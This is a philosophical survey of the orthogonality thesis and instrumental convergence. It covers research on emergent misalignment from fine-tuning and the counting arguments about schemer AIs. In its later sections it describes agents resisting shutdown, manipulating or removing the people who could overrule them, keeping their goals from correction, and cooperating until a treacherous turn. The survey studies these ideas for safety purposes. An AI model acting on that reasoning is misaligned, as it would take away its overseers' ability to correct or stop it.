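A moral belief might motivate an agent less than some other desire does. Smokers who sincerely believe that they should stop often light another cigarette. Similarly, a machine could have some inclination to spare a wetland and a far stronger one to make paperclips. To rule this out, a critic has to claim that moral beliefs outweigh every possible desire, but many internalists accept that other motives can outweigh them.

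A highly intelligent agent might not have the beliefs that would motivate it to act morally. This is harder to defend for a superintelligence, which has broad abilities, than for a system that excels only at science and strategy, but even the narrower system could be very dangerous.

**Alien minds.** It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Natural selection is a rough analogy, since it produced wings and eyes without having any beliefs. If a far more capable process of this kind could serve any goal, it would have no beliefs through which moral truth could influence what it did. This is the most speculative of the three, since nobody has shown that such a process could match an intelligent agent at everything.

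Bostrom claims only that agents with strange goals are possible, so he needs just one of these arguments to succeed. The one about stronger desires is the most convincing because it relies only on what people already observe in one another.

### Irrational without being unintelligent

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows how much it will hurt and that he will be the one in pain. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit called this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and thought it irrational.

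Bostrom argues that an agent can have an irrational preference and still be highly intelligent. This is his reply to the objection that, if a preference can be irrational without involving a false belief, wanting only paperclips may be irrational and a superintelligence would see this. Parfit's man could compare surgeons, predict his recovery time and negotiate the lowest price with great skill. His mistake, if he makes one, is in what he cares about, which intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not cover. Bostrom says the same about moral facts. Even if any fully rational agent would understand them and act on them, an agent could be excellent at planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires.

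Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at planning because that skill largely determines what a system can do to the world, though the definition may seem chosen to suit his argument. A machine could design a better pump for draining wetlands even if we called it irrational. A critic would have to show that skill at planning cannot grow very far without the rest of rationality, and Parfit's example doesn't show that.

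In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Petersen argues that the man would also be bad at planning. He borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense, who shares the man's indifference and schedules surgery for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to outwit her later self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, even though her later self will remember the plan. Petersen concludes that she is more like someone whose goals change twice a week than like one agent with an odd preference.

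Hortense plans badly because her goals change, but a strange goal can stay the same. Street, who was defending indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, also described a creature whose psychology changes every week so that it feels pain calmly on Tuesdays. That creature could schedule its operations for Tuesdays without any conflict with its later self. A machine that always wanted paperclips would have no such conflict either.

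### From rational goals to ethical ones

Immanuel Kant held that reason does more than find means to ends, and that a fully rational agent would also be fully moral. In a 2010 paper on the future of machine intelligence, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if Kant is right and rationality grows with intelligence, machines that rapidly became more intelligent would become more moral just as quickly. Their makers would also find it harder to set their values, since a later machine could reject those values as irrational. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume, but he was not certain.

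Kantians derive morality from consistency. For example, someone who borrows money on a promise he means to break relies on people trusting promises, so he could not consistently want everybody to act as he does. Myers and Everett mention the philosopher Alan Gewirth's version of this argument as a reason some writers expect AI systems to converge on morality. Roughly, Gewirth argues that every agent needs some freedom in order to act and must therefore claim a right to it. If it has that right because it is an agent, consistency requires it to grant the same right to all other agents.

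The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. An AI that makes paperclips needs electricity, but it can get some without thinking that anyone owes it any. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that a thoroughly consistent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. Even if Kantians can show that such a Caligula is irrational, Bostrom could agree and keep his thesis. To refute it, they would have to show that nobody who is irrational in that way can be very good at planning.

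Petersen tries to reach a similar conclusion from claims that Bostrom already accepts. He starts from the vagueness of most goals. A machine told to maximise paperclips would have to know whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap at a touch. It would also have to decide whether something is still a paperclip if the machine has turned all the paper into paperclips, leaving none for it to hold. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

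Petersen argues that people learn what they finally want, as when Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, and that a machine could too. The difficulty is what he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal already, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard people use is coherence, meaning how well their goals and beliefs fit together. For example, a goal that both required and prohibited tiny paperclips would be incoherent, and the machine would have to revise it.

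Software can copy itself, so a machine making plans for next year is planning for successors that may be copies or new programs. Bostrom suggests that a shared goal might unite these successors more than a shared body or memory does, and he calls such a series a "teleological thread". Petersen extends the thread back to the human designers. They wanted paperclips that people could use, and a machine working out what its goal meant would take that into account. But the designers' goals are connected to other people's, and Petersen thinks the machine would find no sharp line at which to stop. It would therefore look for the most coherent way to fit everybody's goals together, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

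The argument is strongest on learning. A machine that has to find out what its makers meant by "paperclip" will probably learn a good deal about what they wanted paperclips for. The argument is much weaker when it extends the machine's concern for its successors back to its makers. A woman whose parents raised her to be a concert violinist can understand exactly what they hoped for and still choose another career. A machine has reason to care about its successors because they will pursue its present goal, but this gives it no reason to adopt the goals of everyone who helped to produce it. Even if it were unsure where one mind ends and another begins, it could still be quite sure that its goal was to make paperclips.

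Petersen himself gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. His case rests on about six claims, and if each had an 82% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 30% (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). He also allows an exception for goals too simple to need learning. His argument does not rule out that people "would still be in serious trouble" if engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, including its alloy and the tolerances of its shape, and such a goal were enough to get a superintelligence going.

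### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection. They reconstruct the usual case for thinking that AI could destroy humanity as an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think that each premise of the argument is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". A machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a goal without questioning it. If they are right, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises.

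Müller and Cannon's main example is a program that plays a board game. An ordinary chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, so it can play brilliantly without endangering anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to take the wider world into account and calculate, for example, that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. An adult playing against a small child also considers more than the board, remembers that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and lets the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could reason about the electricity supply would be unable to reason about the purpose of the game.

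Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume that it could never think "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon call this line between what it can and cannot think arbitrary. They also consider whether a machine might have moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They accept that this could repair the argument for worrying about AI, but say that anyone who relies on it has to defend it.

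They reject the claim that a generally superintelligent machine could have any goal whatever, but they still think that a very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In his view, the Go player can think every thought on the list, but considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, and nobody would call that a limitation. For example, the Go player might consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games won, and the number of wins stays the same, the claim is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the Go player can agree that the claim is true and still care only about Go.

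Müller and Cannon listed four claims that a defender of the usual argument might make about a superintelligence: that it could not reflect on its goals, that it could but would not, that it would reflect without revising them, or that it would revise them but fail to act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first claim because a superintelligence can do any thinking that humans can, and the last because he defines a goal as whatever the machine acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but his case depends on the claim that reflection would seldom change its final goal.

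He imagines a paperclip maker wondering whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. Dung makes the same point with a footballer who wants his team to win, and so has a reason not to become someone who would rather play for the other side.

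Häggström does allow exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and can read its code. It threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts its goal. If the machine complies, the AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker then rewrites itself to value ecosystems for their own sake, because doing so will result in more paperclips.

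### Must an agent that reflects on its goals revise them?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not outgrow its narrow goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal, rather than simply maximising paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips, which proponents of the moral-discovery argument deny.

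Even so, an agent that can reflect on its goal need not revise it. It needs some way to judge whether the goal is worth having, and intelligence does not obviously provide one. Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that people often change their goals after thinking about them. But people have many goals, most of them vague and some in conflict. Someone who loves animals and also loves steak has a conflict to resolve, which a machine with one precise goal might not have. A machine with goals as vague and conflicting as a person's could well revise them, and the result would depend on which goals it started with.

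If this is right, both premises of the argument that Müller and Cannon criticise can refer to general intelligence. A machine could be intelligent enough to escape human control and examine its goals, and still keep a goal that is terrible for people. But the argument for existential risk then depends on a disputed philosophical view, because it fails if moral truths motivate every sufficiently intelligent agent and favour human survival. Häggström is sceptical that they do, but he gives the possibility a probability above zero and holds that it lowers the risk without removing it.

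Sekatskaya, writing in November 2026, is more hopeful, although she does not think that moral truth would compel anyone. People can recognise a duty and break it, and she regards this freedom as part of being a moral agent. She bases her hope on a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. Anyone who cares about babies would refuse it, even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment. She argues that a superintelligence could likewise refuse to delete its concern for humans, provided it truly identified with that concern and people treated it as a free agent with rights instead of coercing it.

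The thought experiment supports Häggström as much as it supports her. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have the same kind of reason to refuse a conscience, because it would make fewer paperclips if it had one. Reflection can protect an agent's existing values whether they are good or bad.

The truth could also lie between a single moral destination for every intelligent mind and complete freedom to have any goal. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path and asks where such paths can end. They all end in the same place if the moral-discovery argument is sound, and can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true. But there might be a limited number of end points, each reached by the agents that start near it. Concern for people could be one end point and an exclusive concern for wild ecosystems another.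 A machine's builders would then have less choice about its final goals than Bostrom allows, but they would still have to give it starting goals that lead to concern for people.

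## Do intelligence and values stay separate in minds that evolve or are trained?

Every intelligent animal evolved, and every capable AI system was trained. A critic can therefore accept that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible and still doubt that evolution or training would produce one.

### The evolutionary objection

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no animal ever had a neutral intelligence to which evolution later added values. A living thing has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it dies. Natural selection removes animals that eat poisonous berries, so it favours those that dislike bitter tastes and spit the berries out in time. On Heylighen's account, sight, memory and reasoning developed to serve such preferences.

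Heylighen also makes an argument meant to apply to machines. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen thinks it uses its values to decide what to ignore. He argues that an agent obsessed with paperclips would get lost listing possible obstacles, such as hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds.

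The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs a filter, but the filter need not be good for people. Chess programs face the same number of possibilities as in Heylighen's example, and they beat every human with filters that serve only to win at chess. A paperclip maker could learn to watch wire prices and ignore sunspots. Its plans would only have to be better than its opponents' plans, not the best possible. Evolution has also given similar abilities to animals with very different values. Cuckoos and warblers are both capable birds, but a cuckoo chick pushes the warbler's eggs out of the nest, and the warbler raises the chick.

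Heylighen's argument is stronger for large language models, which learn by predicting human writing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost never add "OK", because writers almost never do. He infers that models learn human values from the same sentences that give them human knowledge, so orthogonality does not apply to them. In his view, a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose human bodies as raw material.

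Heylighen also infers that AI systems have no intrinsic reason to dominate or exterminate people. Animals fight over food and rank because their ancestors had to compete, whereas developers and customers keep the AI systems that please them. He therefore expects such systems to flatter people rather than rebel.

The two inferences are hard to combine. The people who wrote the training text had ancestors who competed for rank, and Heylighen blames that inheritance for wars and coups. A model that absorbs writers' values along with their knowledge could absorb their ambition as well as their kindness. A system with a badly worded environmental goal could also harm people without any urge to dominate them. Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, natural selection would favour the ones that spread best, and these might compete with people for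 electricity.

### Does training pick goals at random?

Evolution is also used to argue for the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems preferences very unlike human ones, and they compare it with natural selection. The usual illustration is that selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this is an extended metaphor without clear premises or a testable theory.

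*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) sets out a related argument that does have clear premises. The premises are that a superintelligence will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, and that only a tiny share of those goals are compatible with human survival. The conclusion is that, unless training strongly favours that share, the superintelligence will probably have a goal that humans would not survive. The researcher Joe Carlsmith has applied similar reasoning to "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training only because they are waiting to pursue something else. A sincerely well-behaved system needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any goal, so there are more ways to be a schemer.

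In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Suppose a neural network learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. Almost all of those that get the 992 examples right give wrong answers for nearly every other pair. If we judged by counting alone, we would expect training to produce a network that has memorised the examples and cannot add. In practice, such networks learn to add numbers they have not seen.

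Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities gives no information about probability unless the possibilities are equally likely, as lottery tickets are. Suppose training could produce any of 1,000 goals, and only one is safe for people. If all are equally likely, the chance of the safe goal is 0.1%. If training makes the safe goal 3,000 times as likely as each of the others, its chance is 3,000 ÷ 3,999, or about 75%. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance. That claim ignores natural selection, which preserves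 variants that work.

But selection acts only on differences that matter at the time. Belrose and Pope discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly every small black dot in its pond is a fly, a frog that aims at dots will eat as well as one that aims at flies, so selection cannot favor one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no hidden fact about what the frog is really aiming at. In their view, a system that behaves properly in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters. Their view is reasonable for frogs, but people worry about superintelligence because it might meet situations unlike any in its training.

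The best reply to their essay came from a commenter who developed this worry further. A network that cannot add will visibly fail on new sums. But a sufficiently able agent with the wrong goal would still give the right answers in training, because that would be its best way to pursue the goal later. Good behaviour in training would then be compatible with nearly any goal. The reply depends on the system already having a long-term goal and being able to deceive people, and the commenter accepts that counting provides negligible evidence about systems that could not realistically scheme in this way.

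Other commenters still count possible goals but give simpler ones more weight, much as AIXI gives more weight to simpler worlds. One of them believes that even with this weighting, unwanted goals would vastly outnumber wanted ones, but doesn't say how to measure simplicity for a neural network.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) gives some support to each side. They trained a program to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, so it became good at the game but acquired the wrong goal. But moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless other wrong goals would still have fitted the examples.

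Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming would arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Part of their case refutes an argument that the probability is high, but this does not show that it is low. Their other evidence is indirect. For example, neural networks tend to change their outputs gradually as their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly.

### The price of a replaceable goal

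Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system's goal would be separate from the rest of it. They quote Beren Millidge, whose post *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that engineers could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while it is working. The steelworks planner can switch in this way because anyone can replace its utility function without changing its predictions.

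Millidge argues that such flexibility takes a lot of resources. A planner that might have to serve any goal must keep learning about soil even while it values only paperclips. Training a system on one reward until it responds well without much planning takes fewer resources. A courier who has driven the same round for years hardly needs a map, but is not much use in another town. Many systems that learn from reward are like this courier, and a policy that suits one reward may be very bad for another.

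This is a good reason not to picture a trained AI as a general intelligence into which any goal can be inserted. It does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in design, because engineers could train a separate system for each goal. One of Millidge's readers drew a more worrying conclusion from the same premise. If systems are easiest to align with the kind of task they were trained on, chatbots should be easy to align with friendly conversation, and agents trained on long strategic games with seeking power.

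Large language models are more flexible than the courier. The same model will plan a paperclip factory for one customer and a tree nursery for another, and in a product with so many uses, the benefits of this flexibility outweigh its drawbacks. Another reader suggested that such models can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, which is a wide range but much narrower than the one Bostrom has in mind.

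### Values that change with understanding

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that agents' values change as they become more intelligent, but that they do not all end up with the same values. She calls intelligence and values oblique, like lines that meet at an angle other than a right angle.

Her most persuasive argument is that learning can unsettle the concepts an agent uses to describe its goal. Human values developed long before physics, and some people who learn physics begin to doubt that free will or morality is real. A machine that wanted to protect species would face a similar problem. It would have to choose between biologists' definitions of a species, which differ in what they include, and decide whether a species that existed only as frozen seeds had survived. Taylor knows of no satisfactory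 method for translating a goal from old concepts into new ones. If she is right, more knowledge could change what the machine was trying to protect even though nobody had altered its goal.

Another of her arguments, which she considers weaker, is mathematical. Suppose that planting trees at the steelworks yields 400 hectares of forest in a wet decade and 100 in a dry one, while splitting the money yields 200 either way. A planner that thinks both kinds of decade equally likely scores planting at 250 and splitting at 200. A second planner thinks a wet decade twice as likely as a dry one, but gives each hectare half as much value in a wet decade. Its scores are:

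- planting: 2/3 × 200 + 1/3 × 100 ≈ 167
- splitting: 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 200 ≈ 133

Both scores are two-thirds of the first planner's, and the same would be true of any other plan, so the two planners always make the same choices. In general, multiplying the probability of each possible world by some factor and dividing the utility of outcomes in that world by the same factor leaves every decision unchanged. Taylor infers that if intelligence affects an agent's beliefs, it probably affects its values too, because an observer can't separate the two by watching its behaviour. But beliefs and values can still be separate inside the machine, as they are in the steelworks planner.

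Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost the same line, though she admits it is unclear what question she is answering. A reader suggested 60 degrees, and neither number is based on measurement. She also says that obliqueness does not imply that a superintelligence would be morally good, and in the comments she says she thinks it is impossible to align one with existing human values. This is more discouraging than the orthogonality thesis for anyone who hopes to build a machine that cares about people or forests, because under that thesis the machine could keep its concern as it becomes more intelligent.

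### Knowing what people value

Heylighen's example of a language model that declines to call murder "OK" supports his claim that models learn about human values, but not his claim that these values will direct their behaviour. The model's answer shows that it has learned what people think about murder. It could have this knowledge without acting on it, like the machine that drains a wetland it knows it should leave alone. To continue a crime novel, a model has to predict the poisoner as well as the detective, and a poisoner who hides the bottle understands that murder is wrong but commits it anyway.

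Moral quizzes cannot settle this, since the poisoner could pass them. A more informative test is to change how a model behaves and see whether its knowledge and skill change too. Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment close to this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws.

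According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

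The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 openly available models they tested showed it consistently. One of the two completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described making the person beg for their life before shooting them.

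Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to misalign models more effectively than fine-tuning on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

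### What changed in the models

These results would be weak evidence about orthogonality if the extra training had simply damaged the models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked for this by fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 sets of examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans, and left out questions about the training topic. They tested ability separately with science questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tasks.

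The score for bad behaviour is the increase divided by the largest possible increase. A model whose rate of bad behaviour rose from 10% to 37% would score (0.37 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.3. The table shows averages over the 13 sets.

| Model | Bad behaviour overall | Hostility to humans | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
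| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability, and four of those six became clearly worse behaved. Models that learned good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Ministral's score is less reliable because lost ability may explain part of it. Most of the models gave fewer coherent answers, and the scores for bad behaviour cover only the coherent ones. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

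Schreiber and Goldstein found a further sign that skill and values can be separated. The models that became misaligned had, on average, completed 93% of their learning on the coding task before misalignment appeared. Stopping training early usually produced a model that could do the task and was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code.

A few thousand examples can therefore make some models much more hostile to people while leaving them about as capable as before. This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's view that language models cannot separate knowledge from values, and it supports orthogonality in practice for models of this kind. But the experimenters did not have full control over the result. When Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express contempt for humanity. The steelworks planner's utility function can be changed without side effects,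 but changing one trait in these models seems to change others, as one would expect if Taylor and Millidge are right that goals and abilities are partly entangled.

Wang and colleagues think the bundles are characters. They found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to kinds of speaker, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On their account, a model learns many characters from its original training text, and training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of similar patterns in four other models and found stories about villains and domination. Readers accept murderers in novels, and a model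 learns from what those characters say, even if authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, as Heylighen assumes.

Others doubt that the models take on an evil character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could largely predict which questions would draw evil answers by measuring how close each question was to the training examples in the model's internal representation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and suggests that it may partly reflect superficial features of the training data, such as the length of the answers. If either explanation is right, it would be an overstatement to say that the models' values changed.

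The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Good values were no more stable in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where four models with different early training all became misaligned after fine-tuning, including one that had started out much better behaved. These models don't resemble Häggström's paperclip maker, which protects its final goal from revision. A model's praise for enslaving humans is also weak evidence about its goals.

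All these experiments change a model's values while keeping its intelligence roughly fixed, whereas Istvan predicts that a machine's values will change because it becomes more intelligent. The closest evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the larger models' greater ability did not prevent it. Domingues and colleagues, using more varied training examples, found no clear relationship with size.

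## Why might an agent with an unrelated goal harm people?

Some of the fine-tuned models expressed contempt for humanity, but an agent could endanger people without having any attitude towards them. The argument for this predates large language models, and its best-known early example is a chess-playing robot.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still cause harm. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers take precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for people's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours, because they help the robot pursue its goal. It can't play chess while it is off, and more computing power would help it play better.

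Omohundro called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge that the agent feels. He notes that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, but most do so because failing to would interfere with much else that they want. He uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. If he is right, it is possible to predict part of what an agent would do without knowing anything about its final goal.

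### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

Bostrom begins with self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. The steelworks planner will make more paperclips over ten years if it is running in the ninth, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. That reason disappears once the agent has nothing left to do. It can also be weak for a program that has copied itself, which loses little when one of its machines breaks.

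Keeping one's final goals is in a sense more basic than survival. If somebody rewrote the planner to want forest, the planner would survive and the paperclips would not get made. Bostrom gives four kinds of exception:

- An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others inspect its code, so that they will trust it enough to make deals.
- Others may care what its goals are and reward or punish it accordingly. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to start promoting a marketer's products.
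- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- It might delete part of its utility function because storing that part costs more than it is ever likely to be worth.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) presents a more general objection. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it has not failed to pursue any of its goals. This may be a fair account of what rationality requires, but it is no reassurance about the steelworks planner, which, like Häggström's paperclip maker, would judge a new goal by its present one before making the change.

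Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal because better predictions lead to better plans, but an agent has no reason to spend resources on becoming more intelligent if they would serve its goal better elsewhere. If it has a reliable adviser, it may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. But an agent with an open-ended goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence would have a very strong incentive to improve itself.

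Better technology lets an agent make more of what it wants from the same materials, but this benefit also depends on the agent's situation. Handloom weavers had good instrumental reasons to oppose mechanised looms, because the looms would make their skills worthless. Even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it required too many resources, served none of its goals or could help a future rebellion.

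Resources are the last of the five. People often gather wealth to impress other people. Bostrom thinks a machine with nobody to impress could still have reason to gather more than a modest amount, because advanced technology would let it use matter and energy for nearly any purpose. It could build faster computers, backups or defences. It could also send out spacecraft that copy themselves, and would have to build only the first. Even an agent that cared only about one small region could use distant resources to protect it. But an agent without efficient ways to gather and use resources might not find it worth the effort, and one that started late might find that its rivals had taken everything.

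Even an agent with a modest goal may keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it acquires more resources to keep checking.

Suppose the agent gives success a utility of 1 and is 99% sure that it has succeeded. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the next adds 0.0009 and the one after that adds 0.00009. The benefit never reaches zero, so an agent with no better option would keep checking for ever. If each check also reduced its utility by 0.0005, it would stop after two. Bostrom himself says that the agent would want unlimited resources only if acquiring them had no relevant downside for it. A small penalty for using resources would restrain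 this agent if the penalty covered everything it could use.

### People as obstacles and as raw material

Although Bostrom's list doesn't mention people, the agent's plans involve them because, as he writes in a footnote, they "might constitute potential threats" and "certainly constitute physical resources".

People can threaten a plan by turning the agent off, changing its goal or building a rival. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats this power to override an agent as an obstacle to almost any goal the agent regards as settled. Suppose the steelworks planner expects to make 10 million paperclips if its owners leave it alone, but there is a 10% chance that they will close the site early, after only 2 million. Its expected total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 million. The risk of closure lowers the expected total by 800,000 paperclips, so the planner would gain by giving up any smaller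 number to remove that risk.

How the planner would respond to people who could overrule it depends on the drawbacks of each option. Clark lists removing them, complying with them, becoming indispensable to them and influencing them among the possible responses. If good accounts were enough to keep the owners happy, the planner would have no reason to do anything worse. Clark argues that even an agent with the correct goal of promoting human welfare might manipulate the few people who could overrule it, though it would have no reason to destroy humanity. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be can instead have an incentive to let people correct it, because it could learn from their corrections.

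People also have things that an agent could use. As Yudkowsky put it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies would supply little compared with the land, metal, water and electricity that people use. An agent could do great harm by taking those, even with no hostility towards people, just as the fish farmer harmed the newts in his pond by letting it silt up.

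The agent does not have to hate people or decide that they are bad for the planet in either case. Unlike Istvan's machine, a paperclip maker would not need to judge how well humans look after nature. It would treat a village of careful conservationists the same way as a mining company if they occupied the same land or controlled the same switch, and it might clear the forest as well.

The same reasoning can produce good behaviour for a long time. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible will cooperate with people as long as that helps it calculate more digits. Bostrom warns that if it ever expects to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". People who had watched it cooperate for years would have seen only how it behaves when it needs them.

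### One outcome or a choice of three

A small example shows how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Suppose the agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on and choose freely among making paperclips, planting forest and calculating digits of pi. We assign each of the four outcomes a utility at random, favouring none and allowing no ties.

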